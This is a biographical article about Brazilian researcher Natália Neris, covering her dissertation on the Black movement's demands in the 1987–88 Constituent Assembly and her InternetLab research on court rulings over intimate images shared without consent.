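# Natália Neris: law, race studies and digital rights research in Brazil

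## Education, posts and the move into digital rights research

Natália Neris (full name Natália Neris da Silva Santos) is a Brazilian researcher who works on law, racial inequality and digital technology. Neris first studied the role of Brazil's Black movement, the organisations and activists campaigning against racism, in writing the country's 1988 Constitution. By 2017 Neris headed a research area on inequality at InternetLab, a non-profit research centre in São Paulo that studies law, human rights and digital technology.

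Neris's career matters to Brazilian debates on technology and inequality mainly because of that second post, in which she ran a programme on how race, gender and class affect people's lives online. The centre's directors believed that few others in Brazil were doing such research at the time. In InternetLab (2017), a report on the centre's first years, they called themselves pioneers in the Brazilian debate on gender violence on the internet. Although they were assessing their own work, the claim indicates how new the subject was. Neris also had an unusual background for the field, with a first degree in public policy and a master's thesis on constitutional history.

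The public record of this career is solid for 2015 and 2017 and thin for most other years.

### Public policy, CEBRAP and a master's in law

Neris's first degree was a bachelor's in public policy management (*Gestão de Políticas Públicas*). Neris mentions both this degree and the master's in the acknowledgements of the master's dissertation, while thanking the teachers from each stage of schooling, but gives neither the university nor the year of the bachelor's. Neris signed the dissertation with the full name, so catalogues list it as Santos (2015), *A voz e a palavra do Movimento Negro na Assembleia Nacional Constituinte*, and a search for Neris's publications needs to cover both surnames.

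FAPESP, the research funding agency of the state of São Paulo, lists two completed scholarships in Brazil in its public profile *Natália Neris da Silva Santos*, with data updated in August 2025. The profile does not give the scholarships' dates or levels, so they could have come before or after the master's. It links Neris to the School of Arts, Sciences and Humanities of the University of São Paulo (USP), but FAPESP takes that affiliation from the last research proposal, so it does not show that Neris currently holds a post there. The research subjects listed are affirmative action, public policies, the Black movement, and gender and sexualities, and do not include technology.

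Neris also spent time in the Law and Democracy group (*Núcleo de Direito e Democracia*) of CEBRAP, the Brazilian Center for Analysis and Planning, a research centre in São Paulo. The dissertation is again the source, and it gives no job title or start date, but it describes help from colleagues there. The legal scholar José Rodrigo Rodriguez gave Neris books and chances to speak and publish. Carolina Cutrupi Ferreira encouraged Neris to apply for the master's programme and suggested changes to the research project. Ferreira appears to have given this advice as a colleague in the group, which would mean Neris was at CEBRAP before starting the master's.

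The master's degree is the best documented step. Neris took it at the São Paulo law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private institution, with a concentration in Law and Development. Marta Rodriguez de Assis Machado supervised the dissertation, a 205-leaf study of the Black movement's demands in the Constituent Assembly of 1987 and 1988. The title page is dated 2015 but the approval date is blank, so the exact day of the award is unknown. The other examiners were Adriano Pilatti of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, and Gislene Aparecida dos Santos and Márcia Lima of USP.

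FGV covered tuition for the master's degree through its Mario Henrique Simonsen scholarship, and Neris credits this support with making it feasible to stay on the course. The Fundação Carlos Chagas, a Brazilian foundation, provided a second scholarship for the degree.

The degree's title, *Mestre em Direito* (Master of Law), is easily mistaken for a qualification to practise law. In Brazil a practising lawyer needs a bachelor's degree in law and admission to the bar, and the known record shows neither for Neris. It is safer to describe Neris as a researcher with a first degree in public policy and postgraduate training in law. The dissertation fits that description, as it is aimed at students of both race relations and law and draws mostly on the documents of a parliamentary process.

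In the dissertation's acknowledgements, Neris thanks "Pretas e Acadêmicas", a circle of Black women in academic life, and then the Black women of the "virtual world", naming the groups Feminismo Negro Interseccional (Intersectional Black Feminism) and Blogueiras Negras (Black Women Bloggers). She thanks them for daily doses of empowerment and teaching, so she knew online Black feminism at first hand by 2015. This is weak evidence for why she later changed fields, since the dissertation's five keywords all concern the Constitution, the return to democracy, the Black movement or anti-racist law.

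### InternetLab

Neris is next firmly documented at InternetLab, a centre that researchers linked to USP founded in 2014. That year Brazil passed the Marco Civil da Internet, its framework law on internet rights, and hosted the NETmundial conference on internet governance. Dennys Antonialli, Francisco Brito Cruz and Mariana Valente directed the centre in the period when Neris appears on its staff. Valente became Neris's most frequent co-author.

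InternetLab's directors gave two main reasons for setting it up outside the university. USP's bureaucracy made it hard to act on research findings, and they wanted more investment and autonomy than it allowed. They were also unhappy with legal research in Brazil, which they thought relied on courtroom practice and textbooks, while judges and lawyers knew little about how the new technologies worked. In its 2017 account, InternetLab responds to these problems by treating research as a form of advocacy. The centre diagnoses a problem, then takes its findings to legislators, courts, companies and social movements. The directors also worried that technology would reproduce the inequalities of Brazilian society, a concern closer to Neris's subject.

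InternetLab is still a non-profit based in São Paulo, and now describes itself as an "independent think tank focused on human rights and digital technologies". Some of the companies it studies have also funded its projects, which doesn't discredit the research but is relevant to readers of its work on platforms. InternetLab's *2020 Annual Report* (2022) attributes 70.5 per cent of that year's funding to foundations and other third-sector organisations, 19.7 per cent to the private sector and 9.8 per cent to development agencies. WhatsApp was among the project funders in 2025, and Google, Meta and TikTok are listed as former funders. InternetLab's policy on funders forbids money that could reasonably be seen as serving private interests against the public interest.

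### Head of research for Inequalities and Identities

InternetLab divides its research into thematic areas and puts a specialist in charge of each. The staff list for 2016 and 2017, in a report dated October 2017, has Neris as *Coordenadora da área de Desigualdades e Identidades*, which InternetLab translates as "Head of Research, Inequalities and Identities". The appointment had therefore begun by October 2017, but the list has no individual starting dates, so Neris may have arrived in 2016 or 2017.

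*Outras Vozes* (Neris and Valente, 2017) is a report for InternetLab on gender, race, class and sexuality in the 2016 municipal elections. It is further evidence of Neris's work with the centre in the same period. InternetLab followed the campaigns week by week, but the 2017 publication date does not prove that Neris was on its staff during the campaigns.

The organisation had thirteen people: three directors, four heads of research, three researchers and three interns. In a team that small, a head of research almost certainly did more than manage, and Neris's name on the title page of *Outras Vozes* confirms that she did.

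Inequalities and Identities is based on the idea of social markers of difference, which is common in Brazilian social science. These markers are traits by which a society ranks people, such as race, gender, class, sexuality, region and disability. In its 2017 description of the area, InternetLab said that they significantly affect how people adopt technologies and use them to participate in social, cultural and political life. The area applied this idea to the standard topics of internet policy, including access, privacy, the sharing economy, activism and freedom of expression. For example, a privacy researcher using this approach might ask whether the law protects personal data, whose data it protects, and whether exposure harms everyone equally.

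The projects of those two years were more concrete than the description. They included the following:

- *O corpo é o código* ("The body is the code"), a 2016 book on legal responses to the spread of intimate images without consent, with a comparative study of the same problem in dozens of countries;
- the election monitoring behind *Outras Vozes*;
- a study, part survey and part qualitative, of how domestic workers in São Paulo got access to the internet and used it;
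- a contribution to the United Nations Special Rapporteur on violence against women, which InternetLab prepared with dozens of other women and organisations;
- meetings with internet companies and civil society groups about violence based on gender and race.

Much of the centre's outreach dealt with the same subjects. In November 2016 InternetLab brought leaders of social movements together with Facebook to discuss the platform's rules on expression and violence. It also worked with collectives from the south of São Paulo to develop a fanzine on online gender and racial violence for schools on the outskirts of the city. In Grajaú, a district in the south of the city, staff met women aged 15 to 60 over a shared lunch to talk about reporting online violence and the legal steps they could take. These activities relate to the area Neris led, but InternetLab does not name the people who carried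 them out, so they cannot be credited to Neris personally.

Three years later, the 2020 description of the area added region to the list of markers and announced an "intersectional perspective". An intersectional analysis studies several markers together because their effects combine. For instance, looking at class and gender separately reveals little about domestic workers' internet use if their situation depends on both. The centre's staff had already taken part in a 2017 panel on online privacy violations as "an intersectional problem".

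In 2017, InternetLab described the markers as shaping how people used technology. By 2020, it was treating the policy issues as products of the social processes that create hierarchies, processes that can reinforce structural inequality or work against it. The area had also begun to cover automated systems. The English text uses "algorithmic bias", but the Portuguese original, InternetLab's *2020 Relatório Anual* (2021), uses *discriminação algorítmica* (algorithmic discrimination), meaning unequal treatment of social groups that automated systems produce or reinforce. The Portuguese term is stronger because it implies a wrong done to someone, whereas a bias can be merely a statistical error. Both texts are unsigned, and it is not known whether Neris contributed to the new wording.

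### After 2017

The record is fragmentary from this point. In 2018 Neris was still working with Valente, a director of InternetLab. *Elas vão feminizar a internet?* ("Will they feminise the internet?"; Valente and Neris, 2018) examined what people in Brazil shared on Facebook during that year's International Women's Week. It was published in *Sur*, an international human rights journal. The collaboration suggests that Neris was still at InternetLab, but does not prove it.

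In 2020 Neris spoke about the surge in online gender-based violence on an online panel of Brazilian feminist activists and academics. The panel discussed the pandemic, online violence and the conservative turn in Brazilian politics. *Anti rights discourse in Brazilian social media* (2023), by the panel's organisers, says Neris had "coordinated two iterations" of *Outras Vozes* with InternetLab, but does not specify what post Neris held at the time of the panel.

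The centre's staff also changed that year. Its directors wrote of a "major renewal – from staff to research topics", without naming those who left or arrived. Neris may well have left at this time, but there is no direct evidence for it. It is not known when Neris left InternetLab or stopped leading Inequalities and Identities.

No reliable source has been found for any doctoral study or later job either, but this is not evidence that Neris left research.

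The later evidence of Neris's standing in the field is all connected with the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which coordinates internet governance in the country. Its library holds a chapter by Valente and Neris (2024) on how to define and study online gender violence, in *Para falar de violência de gênero na Internet*. The year comes from the library's record and may only be the date of cataloguing, so it is weak evidence of what Neris was doing in 2024.

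Neris belonged to the original editorial council of CGI.br's series of collected articles on gender and internet governance. In the fifth volume, *TIC, Governança da Internet, Gênero, Raça e Diversidade* (2026), the editors thank the council's fourteen members by name, without job titles, for their contributions when the series began. The council was formed by 2022 at the latest, because the second collection, *2ª Coletânea de Artigos*, edited by Barbosa, Tresca and Lauschner, was published that year. The series title mentioned only gender in 2022 but included race and diversity by 2026.

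Neris has not explained the move from constitutional history to technology policy in any interview or talk found so far. Neris went from public policy to CEBRAP, then to the master's at FGV, and then to InternetLab. In 2017, InternetLab's directors and staff included active members of CEBRAP, but it is not known whether that connection led to Neris's job there.

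## The archival study of the Black movement in the 1987–88 Constituent Assembly

Neris's main work from before InternetLab is a master's dissertation on Black organisations' efforts to shape Brazil's present Constitution. Neris asked what the organisations demanded from the Constituent Assembly, what arguments they used to show that the demands were necessary and workable, and whether the demands entered the Constitution and in what form.

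Neris builds the study on two ideas about law. She takes from José Rodrigo Rodriguez of CEBRAP the idea that social struggles constantly change the law, and from the American legal scholar Patricia Williams the idea that subordinated groups can use the language of rights to make their problems visible and help reduce inequality. On this view, a failed demand is still worth studying, because the attempt to put a grievance into legal words may matter later.

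Researchers had written about landowners, Indigenous peoples, women and health reformers in the Assembly, but in 2015 Neris knew of no study devoted to race there.

### The Assembly and the movement

The Constituent Assembly wrote the Constitution after the military dictatorship of 1964–1985. Many civil society groups wanted voters to elect a separate body to write it. President José Sarney's plan prevailed instead, and the 559 members of Congress drafted the text alongside their ordinary work. They began in February 1987 and expected to finish that November, but the work took twenty months.

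The campaigners lost that argument, but they won several ways to take part. Under the rules of March 1987, organisations could send written suggestions, and each subcommittee had to hold between five and eight public hearings. Three associations together could also propose a "popular amendment" if 30,000 voters signed it.

Neris uses "Black movement" broadly, for organisations that Black people founded to fight racism or promote racial equality. The most prominent, the Movimento Negro Unificado (Unified Black Movement), held its first public protest in São Paulo in 1978, after police tortured a Black worker to death and a sports club discriminated against Black people. Its activists attacked the official belief that Brazil was a "racial democracy", in which people of every colour lived in harmony as equals. The dictatorship's police considered this criticism subversive and infiltrated the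 activists' meetings.

By the mid-1980s, Black movement activists were preparing for the Assembly. In 1986, 185 representatives of 55 organisations from 16 states took part in a national convention in Brasília. After that year's elections, the Assembly's "Black caucus" had only four members: Benedita da Silva, Carlos Alberto Caó, Edmilson Valentim and Paulo Paim.

### The records and the two phases

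Neris worked mainly from the Assembly's digital archives. A search for words such as *negro*, *racismo* and *quilombo* returned 1,898 suggestions from individual citizens, and 71 results in a separate database for organisations and Assembly members. Neris excluded the submissions from citizens and members and kept seven documents from organisations. Several carry many signatures, so together they represent at least 70 groups linked to the movement.

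Neris next read the minutes of two public hearings on race, along with those of the opening and closing meetings of the Subcommittee on Black People, Indigenous Populations, Disabled People and Minorities and of the Social Order Committee, to which the subcommittee reported. Neris also examined the one popular amendment on race, then compared nine successive drafts of the Constitution with the final text, theme by theme. Published interviews with activists and earlier research provided background.

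The study divides the Assembly's work into two phases. In the decentralised or "popular" phase, from April to June 1987, 24 subcommittees and eight committees wrote proposals without a base text, and outsiders could speak at the hearings. In the centralised or "parliamentary" phase, a 93-member Systematisation Committee combined the proposals into a single draft, which then went to the full Assembly and a drafting committee. Progressives had more weight in the Systematisation Committee than in the Assembly as a whole.

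Conservatives responded by forming a bloc called the Centrão ("big centre") and changing the rules before the full Assembly voted. An absolute majority of 280 votes had been needed to alter the committee's draft, but was now needed to keep a disputed provision, so abstentions and absences worked against the draft.

Race had its own forum in the popular phase, a subcommittee that was supposed to have 21 members. Only twelve came to its first meeting and nine to its second, too few for formal business. Its rapporteur, Alceni Guerra, proposed proceeding as if all members were present and calling in the absent ones for votes. Da Silva objected that members who voted without hearing the debate would not have to confront their own prejudices. She wanted the parties to send people who would attend.

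At the end of the dissertation, Neris returns to the problem that the subcommittee guaranteed a discussion of racism, but mostly among people who already cared about it. The subcommittee may also have kept the subject out of the committees on the economy or public security. One member, Domingos Leonelli, warned activists at the time that the subcommittees were the easy stage because they were "self-segregating", and the later drafts suggest he was right.

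### What the organisations asked for

The resolutions of the 1986 convention covered far more than race. They included a six-hour working day, recognition of domestic work as a profession, public ownership of the health system, the decriminalisation of abortion, and trials in ordinary courts for police who abused their power. Neris distinguishes these demands, which concerned general problems that affected Black people most, from those directly about race. The subcommittee and its parent committee took up the demands about race in their drafts, partly because other committees were responsible for health and security.

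Neris interprets the demands using the American philosopher Nancy Fraser's distinction between redistribution, which changes who has money and resources, and recognition, which changes how a society values a group. Fraser had criticised movements for pursuing recognition alone. Neris finds that Brazil's Black movement of the 1980s wanted both, and links this partly to its activists' closeness to Marxism.

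The fullest arguments come from a dossier by Black women who sat on a São Paulo state council for women's rights. They relied on concrete cases, mostly from newspapers. At one club in Minas Gerais, a Black member accused the management of requiring blood and stool tests from Black members only. In Bahia, a fundraising campaign for a family planning centre put the words "manufacturing defect" beside a photograph of a Black boy holding a penknife. The women also cited São Paulo state police figures of 16 registered racism offences in 1984 and six in 1985. They took the low numbers as evidence of official neglect, because complainants had told them that police chiefs often persuaded people to report an insult rather than racism.

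The Centre for Afro-Brazilian Studies in Brasília made a more legal argument. It proposed that the Constitution provide for punishing discrimination, promoting equality through public spending and preferences, and teaching against racism. It argued that legal equality was necessary but could not by itself undo material inequality, so the state had to treat disadvantaged groups differently. It also wanted federal judges to try discrimination cases, saying that local elites had more influence over state courts.

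At the hearings, speakers such as Lélia Gonzalez, an anthropologist and a leading figure in the movement, used their own lives as evidence against the idea of racial democracy. Neris noticed that members of the Assembly connected race with class more often than the activists did, and that only Gonzalez and da Silva, both women, connected race, class and gender. That combination later became central to the research area Neris led at InternetLab.

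### Six themes from draft to Constitution

Neris's comparison covers six themes. The table sets the subcommittee's draft beside the final text.

| Theme | Subcommittee's draft | Constitution of 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminalisation of racism | No bail for discrimination that violates human rights, or for degrading racial groups in any medium | Racism is a crime with no bail and no time limit, punishable by imprisonment |
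| Equality | Preferences for victims of discrimination in work, education and health | A duty to promote the good of all, without prejudice of race, sex, colour or age |
| Education | Emphasis on fighting racism; compulsory history of Black and Indigenous peoples | History teaching must consider the contributions of different cultures and ethnic groups |
| Culture | A law to set commemorative dates for ethnic groups | The same, with protection for Afro-Brazilian culture and for quilombo sites and documents |
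| Diplomatic relations | No relations with countries that violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Rejection of racism as a principle of foreign relations |
| Quilombo land | Ownership titles for Black communities descended from quilombos | Ownership and titles for "remnants" of quilombo communities occupying their land |

The largest loss was on equality. The subcommittee's draft allowed "compensatory measures", now better known as affirmative action, and stated that they were neither discrimination nor privilege. The Systematisation Committee's first two drafts included weaker language about compensation. The third draft, by the committee's rapporteur Bernardo Cabral, referred only to considering inequalities to protect the weaker party. Cabral's next draft omitted even that, leaving a general aim of overcoming prejudice.

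As a clue to the reasons, Neris quotes an anonymous letter to Guerra that attacked da Silva's proposal on jobs as racist and called Brazil the least racist country in the world. One letter is weak evidence of the motives of 559 legislators, and a better indication is that help for poor pupils with food, transport and school materials stayed in the text almost unchanged. Neris infers from this that members resisted class-based policies less than race-based ones. The movement may also have been divided, since the convention's resolutions did not ask for compensatory measures.

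The order of the drafts makes it harder to blame the Centrão for the losses, because Cabral removed the compensation language before the bloc had formed. Even earlier, the Social Order Committee had dropped the explicit reference to Black and Indigenous history in education when it revised its subcommittee's work. The popular phase therefore produced losses as well as gains, although in her closing chapter Neris dates the weakening from the Systematisation Committee onwards.

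The movement did better on culture. It wanted a national holiday on 20 November, the anniversary of the death of Zumbi, the last leader of the quilombo of Palmares. The Constitution did not create one, but it left room for a later law on such dates. Neris is cautious about this success because the state had already sponsored Afro-Brazilian culture under the dictatorship, while keeping Black activists under surveillance.

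The demand on diplomatic relations began as a call to break immediately with any country that had institutionalised discrimination, while South Africa was under apartheid. The Social Order Committee adopted a ban on relations with countries whose official policies discriminated by colour, and on their companies' operations in Brazil. The Systematisation Committee replaced the ban with general language on human rights, and the word "racism" first appeared in the draft that went to the full Assembly. In the closing chapter, Neris writes that the Constitution prohibits relations with openly racist states. This overstates the result, because the Constitution only lists the rejection of racism among the principles of Brazil's foreign relations.

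### The crime of racism

Brazil already had a law against racial discrimination, the Afonso Arinos Law of 1951, but it classed the offence as a misdemeanour. Activists thought the law had failed. The 1986 convention asked for "race prejudice" to be made a crime with no bail and no time limit on prosecution, and for a special court to try cases.

Guerra thought the law could not punish prejudice, a personal attitude, but could punish discrimination, its visible side. The subcommittee's draft therefore denied bail for any discrimination that violated human rights. A second article covered anyone who belittled, stereotyped or degraded racial groups "through any means of communication". The draft included neither a special court nor the ban on time limits.

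The passage on stereotyping remained, with small changes, until Cabral's first draft. In August 1987 Black organisations from the South and Southeast sent the Assembly a formal protest against attempts to remove the article on discrimination. Cabral's second draft kept a general crime of discrimination but dropped the definition, and with it any mention of race or the media. The text that went to the full Assembly was much the same.

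Caó then proposed an amendment that made the practice of racism a crime punishable by prison, with no bail and no time limit on prosecution. The Assembly approved it by 519 votes to 3. The amendment restored the ban on time limits that the convention had requested in 1986 and put the word "racism" into the article for the first time. The general provision on discrimination remained, but it was weakened to a promise that the law would punish discrimination, without the bar on bail.

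The final wording is stronger on punishment than the subcommittee's draft but narrower in what it describes. The Assembly adopted it in the phase governed by the Centrão's rules. Conservatives who opposed preferences in employment could still vote to punish racists, which demanded little of the state and did not require them to admit that racism was widespread.

### Quilombo land

A quilombo is a community descended from people who escaped or resisted slavery. Activists from Maranhão and Pará, two northern states with conflicts over quilombo land, did the most to put the issue on the movement's agenda. In 1986 rural Black communities in Maranhão held their own meeting to discuss the Constitution. The Brasília convention then asked for land titles for urban and rural quilombo communities.

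The subcommittee's draft guaranteed the titles, without mentioning urban or rural areas. The Social Order Committee's draft went further by declaring the communities the owners and obliging the state to issue the titles, so that ownership would not depend on an official granting it. It also placed the land and all documents on the history of quilombos under heritage protection.

The popular amendment contained almost the same words. Because such amendments came after the committees had reported, its sponsors were probably trying to defend what they had already won. They collected 2,074 of the 30,000 signatures they needed, and the full Assembly never considered the amendment.

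The provision hardly changed until the full Assembly began its revisions. The next draft moved heritage protection to the chapter on culture and limited it to historic sites and documents, so it no longer covered the land as a whole. It also replaced "Black communities" with "remnants of the quilombo communities", the wording now in Article 68 of the Transitional Provisions. The right to ownership and the duty to issue titles remained.

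These drafts kept the basic right, and Neris saw no significant change in them, but the new wording removed the only reference to race and made it less clear whether the land belonged to a community or to its individual members. To explain why so few Assembly members fought the article, Neris cites Fiabani's finding that they believed little quilombo land was left. They seem to have accepted a land redistribution measure because they underestimated how much land it covered.

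### Evidence, later research and the book

Comparing drafts could not have produced that explanation. The drafts show when a phrase appeared or vanished, and the minutes show what people were willing to say in public, but private bargaining left few traces in either. Neris also chose not to reconstruct the parliamentary debates of the centralised phase, so the study is much better at showing when a change occurred than why. Neris acknowledges that the documents could not explain why a movement able to fill the streets in 1988 had gathered so few signatures, and suggests that later studies could pursue the question with methods such as interviews.

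Neris left out the citizens' suggestions, so her study covers the organised movement and not Black Brazilians in general. The Centre for Afro-Brazilian Studies signed three of the seven remaining documents and also co-sponsored the popular amendment. Some of the legal proposals, including the one on preferences, may therefore reflect the views of a well-placed group in the capital more than a national consensus. The convention's resolutions are more reliable evidence of what the wider movement wanted.

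The Assembly's records end before anyone had to enforce the Constitution, so Neris sketches the later history from other sources. Congress passed a law on racism offences in 1989 and made Afro-Brazilian history compulsory in schools in 2003. University quotas became federal law in 2012, although the Assembly had rejected the wording on compensatory measures. These later laws partly support the study's premise, because activists kept using the language of rights until they won. They also suggest that the constitutional text mattered less than the campaigning that followed.

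In *Resistência democrática*, published for the Constitution's thirtieth anniversary, Gomes and Rodrigues (2018) found that the Constitution had limited political reach on race and that most of the progress came through the laws that implemented it. Neris's assessment is similar but gives more weight to the presence of the word "racism" in the Constitution of a country that had long denied the problem.

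The other article, Garrido's *Atuação militante de Lélia Gonzalez na discussão da Constituição Federal de 1988* (2018), focuses on one activist, Gonzalez. Garrido argues that activists' participation exposed legislators to the case for Black rights and made social demands more visible. Neris's account of the subcommittee suggests that this effect was limited, because so few legislators attended.

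The university's online record for Santos gives the date 9 April 2015, which may be the day of the defence. In 2018 Letramento, a publisher in Belo Horizonte, released the book based on the dissertation. No review of the book has turned up.

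## Court decisions and fieldwork on intimate images shared without consent

Neris's dissertation dealt with how law is made, but at InternetLab Neris joined a study of how courts applied existing law to a new problem, the spread of sexual or nude images without the consent of the person shown. In 2013 two Brazilian teenagers killed themselves after former boyfriends put intimate videos of them on social media. Activists, journalists and legislators widely agreed that the law was inadequate. Valente, Neris and colleagues (2016) set out to test that view in *O Corpo é o Código*.

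The title page lists Mariana Giorgetti Valente, Natália Neris, Juliana Pacetta Ruiz and Lucas Bulgarelli as authors without dividing the work among them, so the findings belong to all four. The Ford Foundation funded the research, which ran from 2015 to 2016. Part of the book grew out of a 2015 article that Valente, Neris and Bulgarelli signed as members of the research team. Neris was therefore working with InternetLab by 2015, earlier than the centre's staff list shows.

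### Ninety decisions from São Paulo

The team searched the online records of the São Paulo Court of Justice, the largest court in Brazil, and looked only at appeals because there were too many first-instance cases to read. Searches for "revenge porn" and its Portuguese equivalent returned no results because the judges did not use the term. The researchers then paired seven expressions, including "nudity", "intimate photo" and "sexual relations", with seven others, such as "internet", "WhatsApp" and "YouTube", and sorted the results by hand.

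At first they kept only cases between people who had been romantically involved, which left 36 decisions. They dropped this condition when they saw that appeal rulings often include little about the facts, and the total rose to 90. The decisions they cite date from 2005 to August 2015. Several concern the same dispute, so the figures are numbers of rulings, not victims.

| Type of case | Decisions | Result on appeal |
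|---|---|---|
| Criminal, adult victim | 18 | 15 convictions |
| Criminal, victim under 18 | 17 | 9 against the defendant, 8 in favour |
| Civil, against individuals | 16 | 9 awards for moral damages, 1 for financial loss |
| Civil, against internet providers | 38 | 24 left the earlier ruling in place |

In one further criminal case the victim's age was unclear.

The adult criminal cases surprised the researchers. Only two of the 18 were prosecutions for offences against honour, the usual category at the time for spreading an adult's intimate images. Most of the others involved threats, extortion or rape, with the images used to pressure the victims. Much of the harm therefore took place in private, before anything appeared online. One man threatened to publish nude photographs of his former partner unless she dropped a lawsuit over their shared property. Another used images from a relationship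 to force a woman to have sex with him.

Motives also varied more than the term "revenge porn" suggests. Valente and colleagues found explicit revenge in only 15 of the 90 decisions, and a previous relationship between the parties in 39. They preferred "non-consensual intimate images" but kept "revenge porn" in the subtitle so that people could find the book. A prosecutor they interviewed objected that "revenge" suggests the woman did something wrong and that "pornography" condemns the image.

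Damages against individuals ranged from R$2,000 to R$35,000. In one dispute, sexual photographs said to show a bank employee went to 48 email addresses, and she sued everyone on the list. The court held a colleague liable for forwarding the message to just one person but cut the award from R$8,000 to R$2,000, reasoning that the plaintiff could otherwise collect more than R$200,000 in total. Different judges left a R$6,000 award against another recipient unchanged.

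### Gender, class and race in the rulings

The researchers did not select cases by sex, but nearly all the victims were women or girls. The adult criminal cases included one male victim, whom a sex worker had blackmailed. Five civil decisions involved men, including a mayor and a councillor.

To explain this pattern, the authors draw on the anthropologist Henrietta Moore, who treats violence as a way of defending a threatened identity or position of power. On this account, a man who exposes a woman punishes her for stepping outside the role he expects of her. This broader idea of punishment covers cases with no declared wish for revenge. However, it comes more from theory and interviews than from the rulings, which rarely describe motives.

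The judges almost always treated the harm as an individual injury. Only one judge, in one decision, based compensation on the fact that society judges women's sexual lives more harshly than men's. In a case involving two adolescent *travestis*, a Brazilian transfeminine identity, the judge described them as boys dressed as women and traced the word "drag" to "dragon". In *Revenge Porn e o Corpo Exposto nas Decisões do Superior Tribunal*, Correa and Lana (2021) later studied a similar question in a higher court's civil rulings, examining how they framed women's bodies and sexuality.

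Class appears in the rulings mainly through the victim's occupation. Judges mentioned that one woman was a well-known businesswoman, another a lawyer with her own firm and a third a doctoral student in biology. One judge wrote that the claimant was "a flight attendant and not a prostitute". The authors read such remarks as a sign that judges thought the harm was more serious when the victim had social standing.

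The authors discuss race much less in their analysis of court decisions than in their fieldwork. In their discussion of web addresses, they quote a ruling about nude photographs on a blog whose address means "Black and mulatto women of Brazil", but do not comment on its racial framing there.

One footnote connects the book to Neris's earlier subject. It compares the difficulty of proving revenge with the difficulty of proving racist intent, and cites a 2015 survey of racism cases by Machado, Santos and Ferreira. In that survey, most acquittals were based on a lack of proven intent. Machado is the surname of Neris's supervisor, Santos is the surname used for Neris in library catalogues, and Ferreira is the surname of a CEBRAP colleague.

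### When the victim was under 18

Brazil's Statute of the Child and Adolescent makes it a crime to produce, share or possess pornographic images of minors. Prosecutors can act without a complaint from the victim. The authors expected this law to be the more protective one, but defendants won eight of the 17 appeals. In six of those eight, the court overturned or softened a lower court's ruling.

The judges' reasons show where the protection failed. The statute defines pornography as explicit sexual activity or the display of genitals for mainly sexual purposes. One man photographed his former girlfriend in her underwear, supposedly for a modelling agency, and the pictures then spread. The judge held that they were not pornographic, so her lack of consent did not matter. Another defendant had published explicit images of himself with a girl. The court acquitted him because she was at university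 and had been engaged, so he might have thought she was an adult. It added that the law mainly protected young people who kept a certain sexual innocence, a condition the statute does not contain.

Valente and colleagues conclude that adolescents may be less protected than adults, but their figures do not establish this because the two groups of cases involved different crimes. A court can convict someone of extortion without deciding who spread an image or whether it was pornographic. Both prosecutions for spreading images of adults failed on procedural grounds. The team also excluded ordinary child pornography cases, the kind legislators wrote the statute to address. The acquittals do show that a law against paedophilia was poorly suited to images that teenagers and their partners had made themselves.

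### Claims against platforms

Google was a party in 23 of the 38 decisions on internet providers. Platforms and hosting companies brought 30 of the appeals, which suggests that victims had usually won at least part of their claim in the lower court. The study also acknowledges that companies can better afford to appeal.

Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil of 2014, changed the rules during the period they studied. Under Article 19, a platform was liable for users' content only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. Article 21 made an exception for nudity and private sexual acts, for which a platform could be liable if it failed to act diligently after the person shown notified it. Congress added the exception late in the process, after the two suicides of 2013.

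The notice has to identify the material specifically, and the courts had disagreed on what that meant. Seven decisions required the victim to supply the exact web address of each image, and six did not. Five of those six came from two disputes. All six predated the new law, and every ruling the team found on this point from its approval onwards required the address. Victims and their lawyers described the result as endless work, because new copies appeared while a company or judge was still considering the old ones.

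It was too early to measure the law's effect, and court records would reveal little of its success, since a victim has no reason to sue a platform that removes an image promptly. Judges were also slow to use the exception in Article 21. Two rulings in 2015 concerned sexual images but applied the general rule in Article 19. But in a 2014 case, a woman had reported a false profile to Facebook, which waited for a court order. The court ordered Facebook to pay R$10,000 for waiting and cited Article 21 in support.

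### The cases that appeal records miss

The team found few prosecutions for spreading adults' images partly because it was searching Court of Justice decisions. Offences against honour carried short sentences, so they normally went to special criminal courts for minor offences. Appeals from those courts go to a panel of first-instance judges and never reach the Court of Justice.

Many victims did not get that far. They had to hire a lawyer and file a private prosecution within six months of learning who was responsible. When the researchers asked a public defender what someone without money could do, she answered, "sit and pray". In the two cases the team found, one victim filed too late and the other corrected her lawyer's paperwork after the deadline.

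The Maria da Penha Law of 2006, on domestic violence against women, allowed cases to bypass the minor-offence courts when the parties had been in a relationship. It also gave access to protective orders and specialised public defenders. Judges applied it in only two of the 90 decisions. Lawyers and prosecutors seem not to have invoked it, and the authors found no sign that judges were refusing to use it.

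To learn about cases outside the records, the team held 15 in-depth interviews with lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders, activists and others who dealt with the problem. Gisele Truzzi, a lawyer specialising in such cases, described three "sieves of shame". A victim must first tell her family, then a lawyer or the police, and finally the court staff and judge who will see the images. Many stop pursuing the case once the material is offline. A police chief said that victims often delete messages that could serve as evidence.

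Figures from the helpline of SaferNet, a Brazilian organisation that handles reports of online abuse, give some idea of who is missing. In 2014, 81 per cent of the victims who used its services were female, and most of those seeking help over exposed images were adolescents. The figures also leave out victims who told nobody. The interviews have a similar limit, because most accounts of victims' experiences come from the professionals who assisted them.

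### The "Top 10" lists

The fieldwork on "Top 10" lists covered girls whose cases were unlikely to appear in court records. In Grajaú and Parelheiros, two poor districts in the south of São Paulo where more than half the residents are Black, teenagers made videos ranking girls, mostly aged 12 to 15, by their supposed sexual behaviour. They took pictures from social media profiles and added names, schools and insults. The videos circulated on YouTube and WhatsApp and were often updated weekly. The insults also appeared on walls near the girls' homes and schools.

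The researchers interviewed two activists, followed their work and observed a hearing at the state legislature in June 2015. Many of the videos contained no nudity, so neither the pornography provisions nor Article 21 clearly applied. A private prosecution would have required an adult to act on a girl's behalf, and many girls were hiding the matter from their families. One activist said the police there did not exist to help them.

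According to the activists, health workers dismissed the graffiti as boys' mischief, and some teachers blamed the girls. A feminist collective brought more than 50 people together to paint over one wall. By the next day someone had erased the more militant slogans, although nobody had ever removed the original insults.

This case study is the book's best evidence that class, race, age and gender work together, because poverty and distrust of the police blocked access to remedies the law provided. But it is only one case, which the authors saw mainly through two activists, and it cannot show how common the lists were.

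### Criminal law and other remedies

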